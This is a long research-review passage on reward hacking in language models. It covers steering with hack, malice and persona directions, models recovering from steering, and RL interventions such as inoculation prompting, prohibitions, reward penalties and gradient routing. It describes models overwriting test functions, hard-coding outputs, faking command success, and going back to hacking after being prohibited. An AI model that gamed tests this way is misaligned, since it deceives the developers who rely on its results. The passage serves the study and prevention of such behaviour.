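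Writing the specification into the prompt worked about as well as steering, but most of the reduction in hacking disappeared when the task included a sentence telling Qwen to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. Meek and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer steering, but they didn't give the steered model the same sentence, so their results don't show that steering is harder to undo.

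The specification direction shows how easily a team could get a null result from a direction that works. With the floor at 10, hacking fell by 7 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 22 to a rise of 8. But adding the same direction at 16 cut hacking to 3%. *Breaking Bad* reports a similar case in Gemma, where subtracting desperation did not lower cheating at a dose of 0.06 but lowered it from 42% to 28% at 0.12.

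### Hack directions in other models

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, reports that subtracting a cheating direction reduced a coding model's cheating but also its legitimate solutions. Without steering, the model cheated on 7.8% of 103 ImpossibleBench tasks, or about eight of them. Subtracting the direction only while the model read the prompt cut this to 3.8%, and subtracting it throughout cut it to 1.0%, or one task. Legitimate solutions fell from 23.3% to 12.6% with prompt-only subtraction and to 13.5% with subtraction throughout.

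Steering during the prompt roughly halved both cheating and honest solutions, as we would expect if the model had got worse at everything. Steering throughout is more convincing because it removed seven-eighths of the cheating but only about two-fifths of the honest solutions.

On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, steering only during the prompt eliminated cheating, and the model legitimately solved 31.3% of tasks. With steering throughout, it cheated on 6.3% and legitimately solved 50%. Those percentages would fit a set of 16 tasks, in which case the two cheating rates differ by one task. The thesis concludes that the model mostly commits to cheating while reading the prompt, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from such small numbers.

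The thesis also found that effective suppression required steering several layers at once, while Meek and colleagues needed only one in Qwen. A team that steered only one layer in the thesis's model could have got a null result and wrongly concluded that the model had no usable cheating direction.

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of harmless examples and hacks, and placed each in a text game with extra actions for gaming the score, such as choosing an easy grader. The version trained only on hacks scored highest (0.97) on a monitor that detects hacking from activations, but only 1.9% of its actions were exploits. A version trained on a mixture scored 0.89, and 45% of its actions were exploits. Subtracting a hack direction reduced exploits in some of the mixed versions, but Wilhelm and Kao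 say the effect is not universal. So a model can strongly represent hacking but rarely hack, and subtracting a direction built from hacks may fail to control them.

### Why both accounts expect this to work

If the independence claim is true and Qwen hacks out of a narrow habit, such as writing a special case for any input that keeps failing, that habit must leave some trace in the activations. Comparing hacking with declining is a good way to find it. If the character account is true, the same comparison should find the dishonest or corner-cutting side of the persona. Subtracting the direction should reduce hacking in both cases, so the likelihood ratio for that result is close to 1.

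The optimised direction is even weaker evidence about causes, because the team trained it to make Qwen write that it shouldn't cheat. All of these results come from a frozen model, so none of them test the substitution claim.

A hack direction is more useful as a positive control. Suppose a team subtracts a malice direction from Qwen at the same layer, on the same 30 tasks, and hacking doesn't change. Because subtracting the hack direction did reduce hacking there, the team knows that steering at that layer can change this model's hack rate and that the model doesn't recover from every intervention. If the hack direction had also failed, the team could conclude almost nothing from the null result for malice.

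The control has to use the same model as the experiment it checks. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* tested steering on questions with tempting wrong answers. A Llama model gave the tempting answer 31% to 69% of the time, depending on the steering strength. In R1-Distill, a model trained to imitate a reasoning model, the rate changed by at most five percentage points at one of the layers tested, with no steady trend, so a successful control in Llama would have been misleading about R1-Distill.

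Even a good control makes a null result for malice only slightly stronger evidence. In the invented malice experiment, a null result raised a person's confidence in the independence claim from 50% to 57%. If the control raised the chance that the model doesn't compensate from 0.8 to 0.9, that confidence would rise to 58% instead. If the chance of sufficient coverage also rose from 0.6 to 0.9, it would reach 63%.

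### Lying in stories

Some evidence suggests that the hack direction contains more than a coding tactic. Meek and colleagues had Qwen write short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. In one, a father has overslept and missed his daughter's scene in the school play, and she asks whether he saw her. They used six such prompts and generated 20 stories for each at every steering strength.

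Across the six prompts combined, the character lied in 33% of unsteered stories. Adding the hack direction at a strength of 16 raised this to 56%, too large a change to be chance. Subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rate to 27%, which could easily be chance. In the story about a job candidate with an exaggerated résumé, subtracting the direction raised the rate of lying from 70% to 90%.

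A habit of special-casing test inputs wouldn't make a fictional father lie about a play. The direction also makes words such as "trick", "disguised", "cunning" and "sinister" more likely. This modestly supports the character account, since it suggests that whatever distinguishes hacking from declining overlaps with deceit in general.

It is only modest because a model can represent deceit without that representation driving its behaviour. Qwen needs some concept of trickery to write about a liar, and may use the same concept to recognise its own plan as a trick, whatever led to the plan. The declining segments also include explicit remarks that something would be cheating, so the contrast would inevitably capture some language about honesty. At a strength of −8, which eliminated hacking in the coding runs, characters still lied in 29% of stories, so different parts of u may affect hacking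 and lying.

An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by building a dishonesty direction from ordinary conversations and splitting u into a part along that direction and a remainder. Each part should keep its original length, so that steering doesn't exaggerate a small component. If most of the reduction in hacking came from the dishonesty part, that would support the character account. If it came from the remainder, u would seem more likely to represent a tactic that happens to resemble dishonesty.

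### How one direction can miss a trait

A dishonesty direction built from conversations might still capture too little of the trait. Suppose a trait affects two coordinates of the activations, x and y. In conversation only x varies with the trait, while in coding both do. A direction built from conversations would then point along x.

Suppose that on a coding task the activations are (4, 3) when the trait is active and (0, 0) when it isn't. Removing the x component, which is the team's direction, gives (0, 3) and (0, 0). The y coordinate still distinguishes the two cases, and later layers can use it. If the model hacks whenever x + y exceeds 2, the removal lowers the total from 7 to 3, so the model still hacks.

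Testing directions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Removing y alone leaves a total of 4, so the model hacks in that experiment too. Each experiment finds no effect, yet removing both coordinates would stop the hack. Ten separate null results for ten traits may therefore be much weaker evidence than one null result for all ten together.

A large dose can hide the same problem. If the team subtracts 6 from x instead of removing it, the activations become (−2, 3), the total is 1, and the model doesn't hack. The direction is still incomplete, but the subtraction is large enough to offset the part it misses. Success at a high dose therefore doesn't prove that the direction covers the trait well. Capping and removal don't overshoot in this way, so they are more likely to fail when the direction captures only part of the trait.

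The team can check the intervention's coverage by training a new classifier on the steered activations from coding tasks. If the classifier can still predict whether the trait is active, the intervention has missed some information about the trait, although the model may not use it.

### Several traits, a subspace, several layers

One remedy is more varied examples. *restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that a direction from one contrasting dataset is often suboptimal, and describes ongoing work to build several datasets for different ways of being dishonest. For reward hacking, a team might want directions for dishonesty, carelessness, eagerness to please and indifference to instructions.

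Subtracting them all at once is risky because they overlap. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.6, subtracting both moves the activations by 1.6 along each, when the experimenter intended 1. It is cleaner to find perpendicular directions u₁ to u_k of length one that span the same subspace, and to remove the activations' component along each:

h' = h − Σᵢ (uᵢ·h)·uᵢ

Meek and colleagues list the lack of such a test among their limitations, since they steered along only one direction at a time.

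*The Assistant Axis* gives some idea of how large the subspace might be. Three models each played 275 roles, and a direction was computed for each role. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among these directions, which is a small number in a space of thousands of dimensions. But the persona components also accounted for 19% to 34% of all the variation in the models' activations during ordinary chats, so removing them might do considerable damage. A suitable control would remove a random subspace that accounts for as much variation.

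Covering more traits makes a null result stronger evidence but a positive result harder to interpret. A subspace built from enough trait directions may also contain much of the hack direction u, so hacking could fall merely because the team had removed the tactic. Measuring how much of u lies inside the subspace would at least show how serious this problem is.

A team could also get a null result by adding the right direction at the wrong place in the model. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of six traits, including evil and sycophancy, in two small models. In each model, the trait directions changed sharply at a particular attention layer, where the model combines information from different tokens, and stayed stable afterwards. Adding a trait direction to that layer's output strongly increased the trait, but adding directions to the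 outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had very little effect.

Three of the layer's many attention heads (units that work in parallel) accounted for most of the effect for all six traits. Steering those heads might be an efficient way to influence many traits at once. However, Izawa and colleagues think the heads mainly control style, so steering them might not prevent a hack such as editing a test file, which a model can do in any style.

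### The Assistant Axis as a broad direction

A simpler candidate for wide coverage is the axis described in *The Assistant Axis*. It is the model's average activation when it answers as the ordinary Assistant, minus its average activation across the roles it has fully adopted. Roles such as engineer and reviewer lie near the Assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

The researchers who introduced capping developed it for this axis. They wanted to keep the model from drifting too far from the Assistant, so they set a lower limit:

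h' = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)·v

Here v is the axis, and τ is roughly the Assistant's typical projection onto it. Capping had to cover several layers at once, and the best settings used 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that try to draw the model into a harmful persona, with no loss on tests of ability. For that kind of misbehaviour, at least, a single broad direction captures much of what matters.

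Reward hacking is a less promising target. In the researchers' simulated conversations, models stayed within the Assistant's range throughout coding work but drifted away from it in discussions of therapy and philosophy. If a coding agent hacks while still near the Assistant end, the cap has little to correct, so the experiment would probably produce a null result whatever caused the hacking.

The axis also measures how far a model is from the Assistant, not how badly it behaves. The "angel" and "demon" roles lie at similar distances, although the demon gives more harmful answers. A model that edits tests because it is too eager to finish the user's task might look like a typical Assistant. A null from capping would then count against the idea that models hack after leaving their usual persona, but not against the idea that the usual persona is inclined to cheat.

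A team could check this before steering by measuring the projection onto the axis in existing transcripts, such as the 42 in which Qwen hacked. If the projection doesn't fall before a hacking edit, the cap targets the wrong thing. A subspace of traits that might lead to cheating would then be a better choice, with the hack direction as a positive control.

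## Models that recover from steering

A steering experiment can also give a null result because the model undoes the steering while it answers. In the invented malice experiment, the 0.8 chance that this doesn't happen was a guess. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) measured one visible form of recovery by steering models towards irrelevant topics and counting how often they broke off and started again.

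### Restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

The researchers asked five open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2) 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they added a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic at every token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions, it wrote about standing, sitting and lying. It then stated that it had made a mistake and explained probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

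A second model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts wherever the answer explicitly restarted, with words such as "wait, that's not right". It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for answering the question and avoiding the unrelated topic. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. The other four models each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials, so the restarts were a reaction to the steering.

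To find the features responsible, the researchers compared answers paired with their own questions against answers paired with the wrong ones, and picked 26 features that distinguished the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for that fall is 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Removing random features with similar activity did not lower the rate. The effect is probably real, but about three-quarters of the recoveries survived, so most of the mechanism must lie outside these features. On 20 new questions, removing the same features cut recoveries only from about 12 answers to 9, which is too few to confirm the effect.

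Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the off-topic opening of a steered answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted only 2% to 3% of the time and improved about half of those answers, so steering mostly hinders recovery. It is less clear how the model stays on topic after restarting, since the steering continues and the relevant text already in the answer explains only about half of the improvement.

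Visible recovery at this rate can't explain a null result for reward hacking. If subtracting malice would cut hacking from 40% to 20%, and the model fully recovered in 3.8% of runs, the team would still see a hack rate of about 21%. A model steered away from malice also writes nothing that looks out of place, so less would trigger a restart. But Llama's recovery rate rose to 14.8% when the prompt told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, and developers often tell coding agents to check their work. The count also misses recoveries in which the model doesn't say it is restarting. The researchers tried using a judge to detect gradual recoveries, but it gave high scores to answers that a human rater did not think had recovered, so they based no quantitative claims on it.

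### Self-repair

Researchers had already studied silent recovery under the name self-repair. To find which parts of a model matter for an answer, they often remove (ablate) a component and measure how much worse the answer gets. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer (the score the model turns into a probability).

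A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's leading answer. Its total effect also includes how later layers change their output when it is ablated. This repair was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than usual. Some late layers also normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less once that answer had weakened. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant.

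Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they removed single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overcompensating for the removal. Normalisation, the step that rescales activations to a standard size, possibly accounted for 30% of the repair. Removing a head's contribution shrinks the total, so rescaling increases the effect of the remaining contributions without any other component having to take over the head's role.

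Later work disagrees about whether the rest is really repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is a counterweight that was there all along. In four models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied it in steps. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until most of the signal has gone. But 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested followed a straight line,

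E = own + γλ

where E is the direction's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and λ is the signal's strength (1 in the untouched model and 0 when the signal is absent). For 52 of them γ was negative, so they opposed the signal in proportion to its strength. The line holds only within the natural range of the signal.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a true backup in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model write "Mary" after a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Removing these heads changed the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues studied the same circuit and found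 that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight line, so the two groups seem to disagree about how much of this repair is dormant. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL to the net response of the other heads and layers, but this net figure could include both backups and counterweights.

The disagreement affects how we should read a weak steering result. Suppose a trait pushes a model towards hacking by 3 units, and a counterweight proportional to the trait subtracts 2. Removing the trait removes both, so the push falls by 1, which correctly reflects the trait's net contribution. Now suppose there is no counterweight, but a dormant backup supplies 2 units once the trait is removed. The push again falls by 1, although the trait had been supplying all 3. We could distinguish the cases by removing the later component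 (the counterweight or the backup) from the unsteered model. Removing the counterweight would raise the push from 1 to 3, while removing the dormant backup would change nothing.

Either mechanism makes an effect harder to detect. If later layers cancelled 70% of a 20-point fall in hacking, a fall of 6 points would remain. From a starting rate of 40%, detecting that takes about 1,000 independent runs per arm instead of about 80. Nobody has shown that the 70% figure carries over from one-word factual answers to a long coding session, so this example shows only what could happen.

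### Recovery with and without further training

These recoveries happen in finished models whose parameters don't change. Llama returned to its subject, and GPT-2 still wrote "Mary", without any reward for doing so. Similar recovery in a coding model would therefore not be evidence for the substitution claim, which is about continued training.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied recovery after further training. They edited the weights of five models to suppress the direction for refusing requests, which cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6% on average. They then trained the models on general instruction data in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, even though training had reversed less than 1% of the edit. The models had apparently come to refuse through a different mechanism. Glass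 and colleagues did not identify that mechanism, and they did not steer again to check whether the old direction still controlled refusals.

This shows that parameters can change to get around a blocked direction, but the models were trained to imitate example answers, not to maximize a reward. In a separate run with reinforcement learning, refusals stayed at 7%, although the reward model gave low scores to harmful answers. The steered models may have refused too rarely for training to reinforce refusal much. The two runs used different data and settings, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

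### Checking whether the model recovered

Suppose a team subtracts a malice direction from a coding model and its hacking doesn't change. The direction may have no effect on hacking, or the model may have restored the malice in later layers. To find out which, the team can measure malice after the layer it steered.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a subtraction at one layer should persist unless later layers add the trait back. Suppose the activations normally have a projection of 8 on the malice direction, and the team subtracts 6 at layer 20. If the projection is 2 at layer 21 and stays near 2 through the final layer, later layers have not restored the trait along that direction. If it climbs to 7 by layer 40, they have put back 5 of the 6. The team should build a separate direction for each layer, because a model may represent the same trait differently at different depths.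 If the team steers only during the prompt, it should also check whether the projection rises again as the model generates its response.

A projection that stays low is still only weak evidence that the trait is gone. The model may represent the trait in coordinates the direction misses, and it may not use the direction at all. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally separates a model doing the task from one that isn't. When scaled down to the size of that change, they did almost nothing. So even successful steering may push a model towards an answer without setting the internal state that normally produces it.

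Blocking the recovery is a more direct test. If the projection climbs back, the team can remove the malice component at every later layer. If particular heads are compensating, the team can hold them at the outputs they had before steering. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the suspected backups at their normal outputs, and the model became much worse at choosing the right name. Freezing is easiest when the steered and unsteered runs share the same text, so a coding team could use transcripts cut off just before an edit to the tests.

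If hacking falls once the recovery is blocked, the trait had a real effect that the recovery masked in the original experiment. The fall can be larger than the trait's net contribution, though. In the counterweight example, freezing the counterweight while removing the trait would lower the push by 3 units, although the trait's net contribution was 1. The team also needs to apply the same block without steering, and while steering with a random direction, to check that the block doesn't reduce hacking by itself.

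### Sounding different and choosing differently

The remaining check is whether steering observably changed the model's character. This isn't simple, because a model can talk like a different character and still make the same choices. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built trait directions for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to moral dilemmas and then had it play economic games. They recorded a judge's rating of the trait, the projection onto the direction, and the model's decision.

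When researchers steered Qwen on altruism, its stated reasons changed along with its decisions. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give away, Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when the researchers steered it away from altruism, and almost never when they steered it towards altruism. In a game about making amends for a past loss, however, the altruism rating tripled under the strongest steering while the payment rose by only half.

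When Qwen was steered towards forgiveness, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving in every game, but in several games it acted less forgivingly. When it had to decide how much money to entrust to a partner who had cheated it before, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also screened the examples used to find the steering directions and extracted the decisions. This overlap weakens the ratings, but it is much less of a problem for a dollar amount.

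A team that tested its malice direction only by whether the model sounded kinder could therefore mistake a change of tone for a change of character. The team should also look at other decisions in the same coding sessions, such as whether the model deletes a colleague's work when a prompt gives it a motive, or admits to a mistake nobody has noticed. It should run these checks while subtracting the direction, because steering Qwen away from altruism had weak and erratic effects, and strong negative steering made it offer more money in two of the games.

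If hacking hasn't changed, its meaning depends on what else did.

| Trait signal at later layers | Other decisions | What the unchanged hacking means |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | Change as expected | The best support for the independence claim, for the traits steered |
| Stays low | Only the tone changes | The direction probably controls style, so the role of character is untested |
| Stays low | No change | The direction is inert or incomplete, or another route carries the trait |
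| Returns | No change | The model probably undid the steering, so the team should block the recovery and repeat the test |
| Returns | Change as expected | Recovery may be partial or limited to some decisions, so the team should again block it |

The pattern in the top row is strong evidence because it includes its own positive control. The steering affected something that governs the model's choices, and the model still hacked. But a backup that restores only hacking could produce the same pattern, so the freezing test is worth running even in this case.

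In the likelihood calculation for the invented experiment, this pattern justifies assigning higher probabilities to the direction being right and to the model not compensating. If both rise to 0.95, while coverage stays at 0.6 and power at 0.8, a person who started at even odds would end up 63% confident in the independence claim. To reach 75%, the team would also need to raise coverage to 0.8 and power to 0.95.

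## Experiments that intervene during reinforcement learning

A test of the substitution claim has to keep one internal route to a hack blocked while still rewarding the hack, to see whether the model learns another route. No team seems to have done this for reward hacking with a character trait, such as malice, as the blocked route. Several teams have intervened during reinforcement learning in other ways, by changing the prompt, the reward or the part of the network that learns from a hack. Their results give some idea of how training responds.

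### Permission to hack

In an Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a Claude model permission to cheat through a system prompt that described hacking as acceptable. This technique, known as inoculation prompting, changed what cheating meant but not the reward it earned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models still learned to hack but didn't become more broadly misaligned.

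Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench. The prompt hinted at two hacks, exiting before the tests run and hard-coding the expected outputs. In the inoculated runs, they also told the model that the only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. They scored each trained model's misalignment as the average of ten measures, eight from simulated conversations and two from scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without inoculation became more misaligned as hacking became more frequent, while inoculated models that learned to hack scored about the same as models that never did.

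The difference is small without the blackmail scenario, which critics consider unrealistic. On the other nine measures, learning to hack raised Llama's score only from 0.265 to 0.298, so there was little misalignment for the prompt to prevent.

Still, hacking can stay high while the model's character looks better, which is consistent with a null result from steering against malice. The result is much weaker evidence about substitution, because a prompt that permits hacking doesn't block any route to it. If anything, it opens an extra route by removing a scrupulous model's objection to hacking. Jose and Stastny mention that such prompts can speed up the learning of hacks.

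Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that portrayed hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But it learned to hack sooner than the ordinary model and ended up more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the ordinary model's five. The change of attitude looked convincing in conversation but did not have the intended effect once reinforcement learning began, and other attempts to alter a trait beforehand could fail in the same way.

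The positive control was another copy trained on documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After this copy learned to hack, it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. Learning to hack had no such effect on the ordinary model. So learning to hack can give a model whatever traits it associates with hackers. If a trait and the hack rate rise together during training, the hacking may be changing the character instead of the other way round.

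### Forbidding the hack

A prompt that prohibits hacking comes closer to a block. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained a small open model, Olmo-7B, with six versions of the system prompt. One told the model not to hack, and another described hacking as misaligned. The model learned to hack under all six, and it learned fastest when the prompt asked it to hack.

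Golechha and colleagues also found no clear benefit from permission, which counts against the production result. But they trained only one model per prompt, and they used a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In their other runs, this penalty was associated with less misalignment, so there may have been too little misalignment for permission to prevent. Their finding that models ended up hacking under every prompt seems more reliable.

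In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Partway through training, after both models had become frequent hackers, the researchers used a new prompt to tell them in the strongest terms that hacking was unsafe and that they must never even consider it. Hacking and reward fell but soon rose again. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prompt.

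The substitution claim predicts this pattern, and it happened quickly. However, the prohibition was an instruction rather than an internal block, so training may simply have taught the models to ignore it and go back to hacking by the original route. Comparing the activations during hacks before and after the prohibition would help to settle this. If the same directions were active in both, the original route had not been replaced.

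The same models are also some of the best evidence for the independence claim. Their scores on six tests of misaligned behaviour stayed near zero, and automated audits found no significant difference between GPT-OSS before and after training. Both models can become broadly misaligned when researchers train them on bad example answers, so they aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov guess that reinforcement learning taught them a set of tricks and only a weak drive to use them. For example, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. In unfamiliar environments the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a ruthless character.

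However, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. The researchers also measured only what the models said and did, not their activations. Most of these tests would not have detected a disposition that appears only in hackable coding tasks.

### A hack that fails and comes back

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked a hack from the first training step. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. Both models date from before developers routinely used reinforcement learning for coding. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed every test earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

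During roughly the first ten steps, many attempts overwrote the function with new tests, but the model's own solution failed them. The models then mostly went back to honest attempts, few of which succeeded. From about step 25 they overwrote the tests again, this time with print statements that couldn't fail, and this soon became the dominant strategy. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

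Wu and Tang suspected that the second wave of hacking came from too little reward for honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama went back to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned.

So one form of the hack stopped earning reward, and the model learned another that did. This resembles substitution, but the first form failed because the model wrote poor tests, not because anyone had interfered with its activations. The result does suggest that substitution depends on how much reward honest work earns. The model is likely to learn a replacement hack when that reward is low, and may never do so when it is high.

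### Directions that training left in place

Wu and Tang built directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They used 60 pairs of sentences on subjects other than code for each direction, and another 20 pairs for validation. They did this separately in the original model, a model trained without access to the tests and a model trained with access. For all three concepts, the directions in the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the original model.

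Yet attempts scored increasingly high along the shortcut direction as hacking spread. Training apparently made the model rely more on a representation it already had, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to adapt existing mechanisms. The rising scores also make it less likely that reinforcement learning had moved the direction since it was last measured, which could otherwise explain a null result.

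The cosine comes from general sentences, so it shows only that the models still distinguish those sentences in the same way. The shortcut direction's effect on the code a model writes could still have changed greatly in strength, as the effects of individual features did in Claude Mythos Preview.

The shortcut direction isn't really a trait direction either. In one of its pairs, a support worker rewarded for closing tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The first behavior is itself reward hacking, so it isn't surprising that the direction separated hacks from other attempts almost perfectly, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance. Deception rose only slightly during training, and awareness of evaluation rose in Phi but hardly in Llama. For these two small models, this is modest evidence against the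 idea that dishonesty drives the hacking.

### Blocking the direction or changing the reward

The team then trained the models with several interventions and measured how often the finished models hacked when they again had access to the tests.

| Intervention during training | Hack still earns full reward? | Phi hacks | Llama hacks | Phi solves honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
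| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | Yes | 72.3% | 53.4% | 6.1% |
| Fixed penalty for a high shortcut score | No | 64.8% | 47.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from a language model acting as judge | No | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1% |
| Proportional penalty for a high shortcut score | No | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0% |

The experiment in the second row comes close to testing the substitution claim, because the researchers suppressed an internal direction but kept the reward in place. Hacking remained common. Wu and Tang explain that the parameters could still change in ways that bypassed the blocked direction, which is nearly the same as the substitution claim.

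The model may have learned to route around the block, but a final hack rate can't establish that. The block may have missed much of the relevant signal from the start, so the model had no need to route around it. Or, if the block was removed for the final test, the model could have hacked by its old route. The evidence would be much better if hacking had dropped early in training and then recovered while the block was still on.

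The most effective intervention left the activations alone and changed what a hack earned. For an attempt whose shortcut score is z standard deviations above the average of its group, the new reward is

r' = r × (1 − α·σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which is above one half whenever z is positive, and α sets the strength. Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. The paper says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but every attempt in a group shares a prompt and would get the same score, so the researchers presumably used activations from the attempt itself.

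The strength matters because it determines whether a hack earns more than an honest failure. A successful hack earns a reward of 3.5. At z = 1 and α = 1, the formula reduces this to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for honest code that compiles but fails. At α = 2, the hack earns −1.6, less than the honest failure. Phi's hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. The fixed penalty, which leaves the same hack with 1.5 at the strength in the table, worked poorly.

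Hacking fell sharply once a typical hack earned less reward than an honest failure, as defenders of the selection argument would expect. But this result can't support the substitution claim, which is about hacks that training still rewards. Using the internal direction also made little difference, since a judge that only read the attempts reduced hacking nearly as much.

*VSPO* (2026) builds steering into the GRPO training loop, so that attempts at the same task differ along the steered direction and the update can favour some over others. The method is meant to make a steered behaviour permanent, but it could also be used to keep a trait suppressed while hacks still earn reward.

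### Sorting updates with a steering vector

Developers can let a model learn a hack but try to confine it to parameters they can remove. Gradient routing gives the model two sets of extra parameters, called adapters. Updates from hacking attempts go to one adapter, and updates from honest attempts go to the other. Developers delete the hacking adapter before release. Because hacking still earns reward during training, training doesn't push the model toward a different hack.

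Routing requires a way to recognise hacks. In 2026, a researcher tested whether a steering vector could do this, using a hack direction built from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat on LeetCode problems by overwriting the test function. It hacked in about 32% of the held-out tests without routing, and in none of them when routing used the hack direction.

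A direction for vampires as opposed to werewolves worked just as well.

The reason was that, to save time, the researcher had added four hacks written by another model to every batch for the first 30 steps, while Qwen wrote all the other attempts. The direction therefore only had to separate the other model's text from Qwen's, and many directions can do that. Even a random one reduced hacking to about 9%. The researcher called the setting confounded and repeated the test using only Qwen's attempts.

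In the repeat, the steering vectors detected hacks poorly: none scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly rewards avoiding false alarms, while a direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. The researcher then dropped the sorting and used the direction only to set the adapters' starting values, hoping that hacks would collect in one adapter. Deleting that adapter cut hacking from 53% to about 20%. But the hack rate after deletion was still 22% when the direction's sign was reversed, so most of the reduction may have come from deleting part of what the model had learned, regardless of what that part was.

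We can't infer from either the success or the failure whether hacking depends on character, because the direction came from hacks and served only to label them. The vampire control is useful for anyone running a trait experiment because it shows that a random direction is a weaker control than a meaningful but irrelevant one. If the researcher had compared the hack direction only with a random one, the difference between 0% and 9% could have looked like an effect specific to the hack direction.

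### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues also proposed steering a model towards a bad trait while training it. Because the steering vector already supplies the trait, the training data put less pressure on the parameters to produce it. The developers remove the vector after training. Inoculation prompting has a similar logic, but it uses a prompt that permits the bad behaviour instead of a vector.

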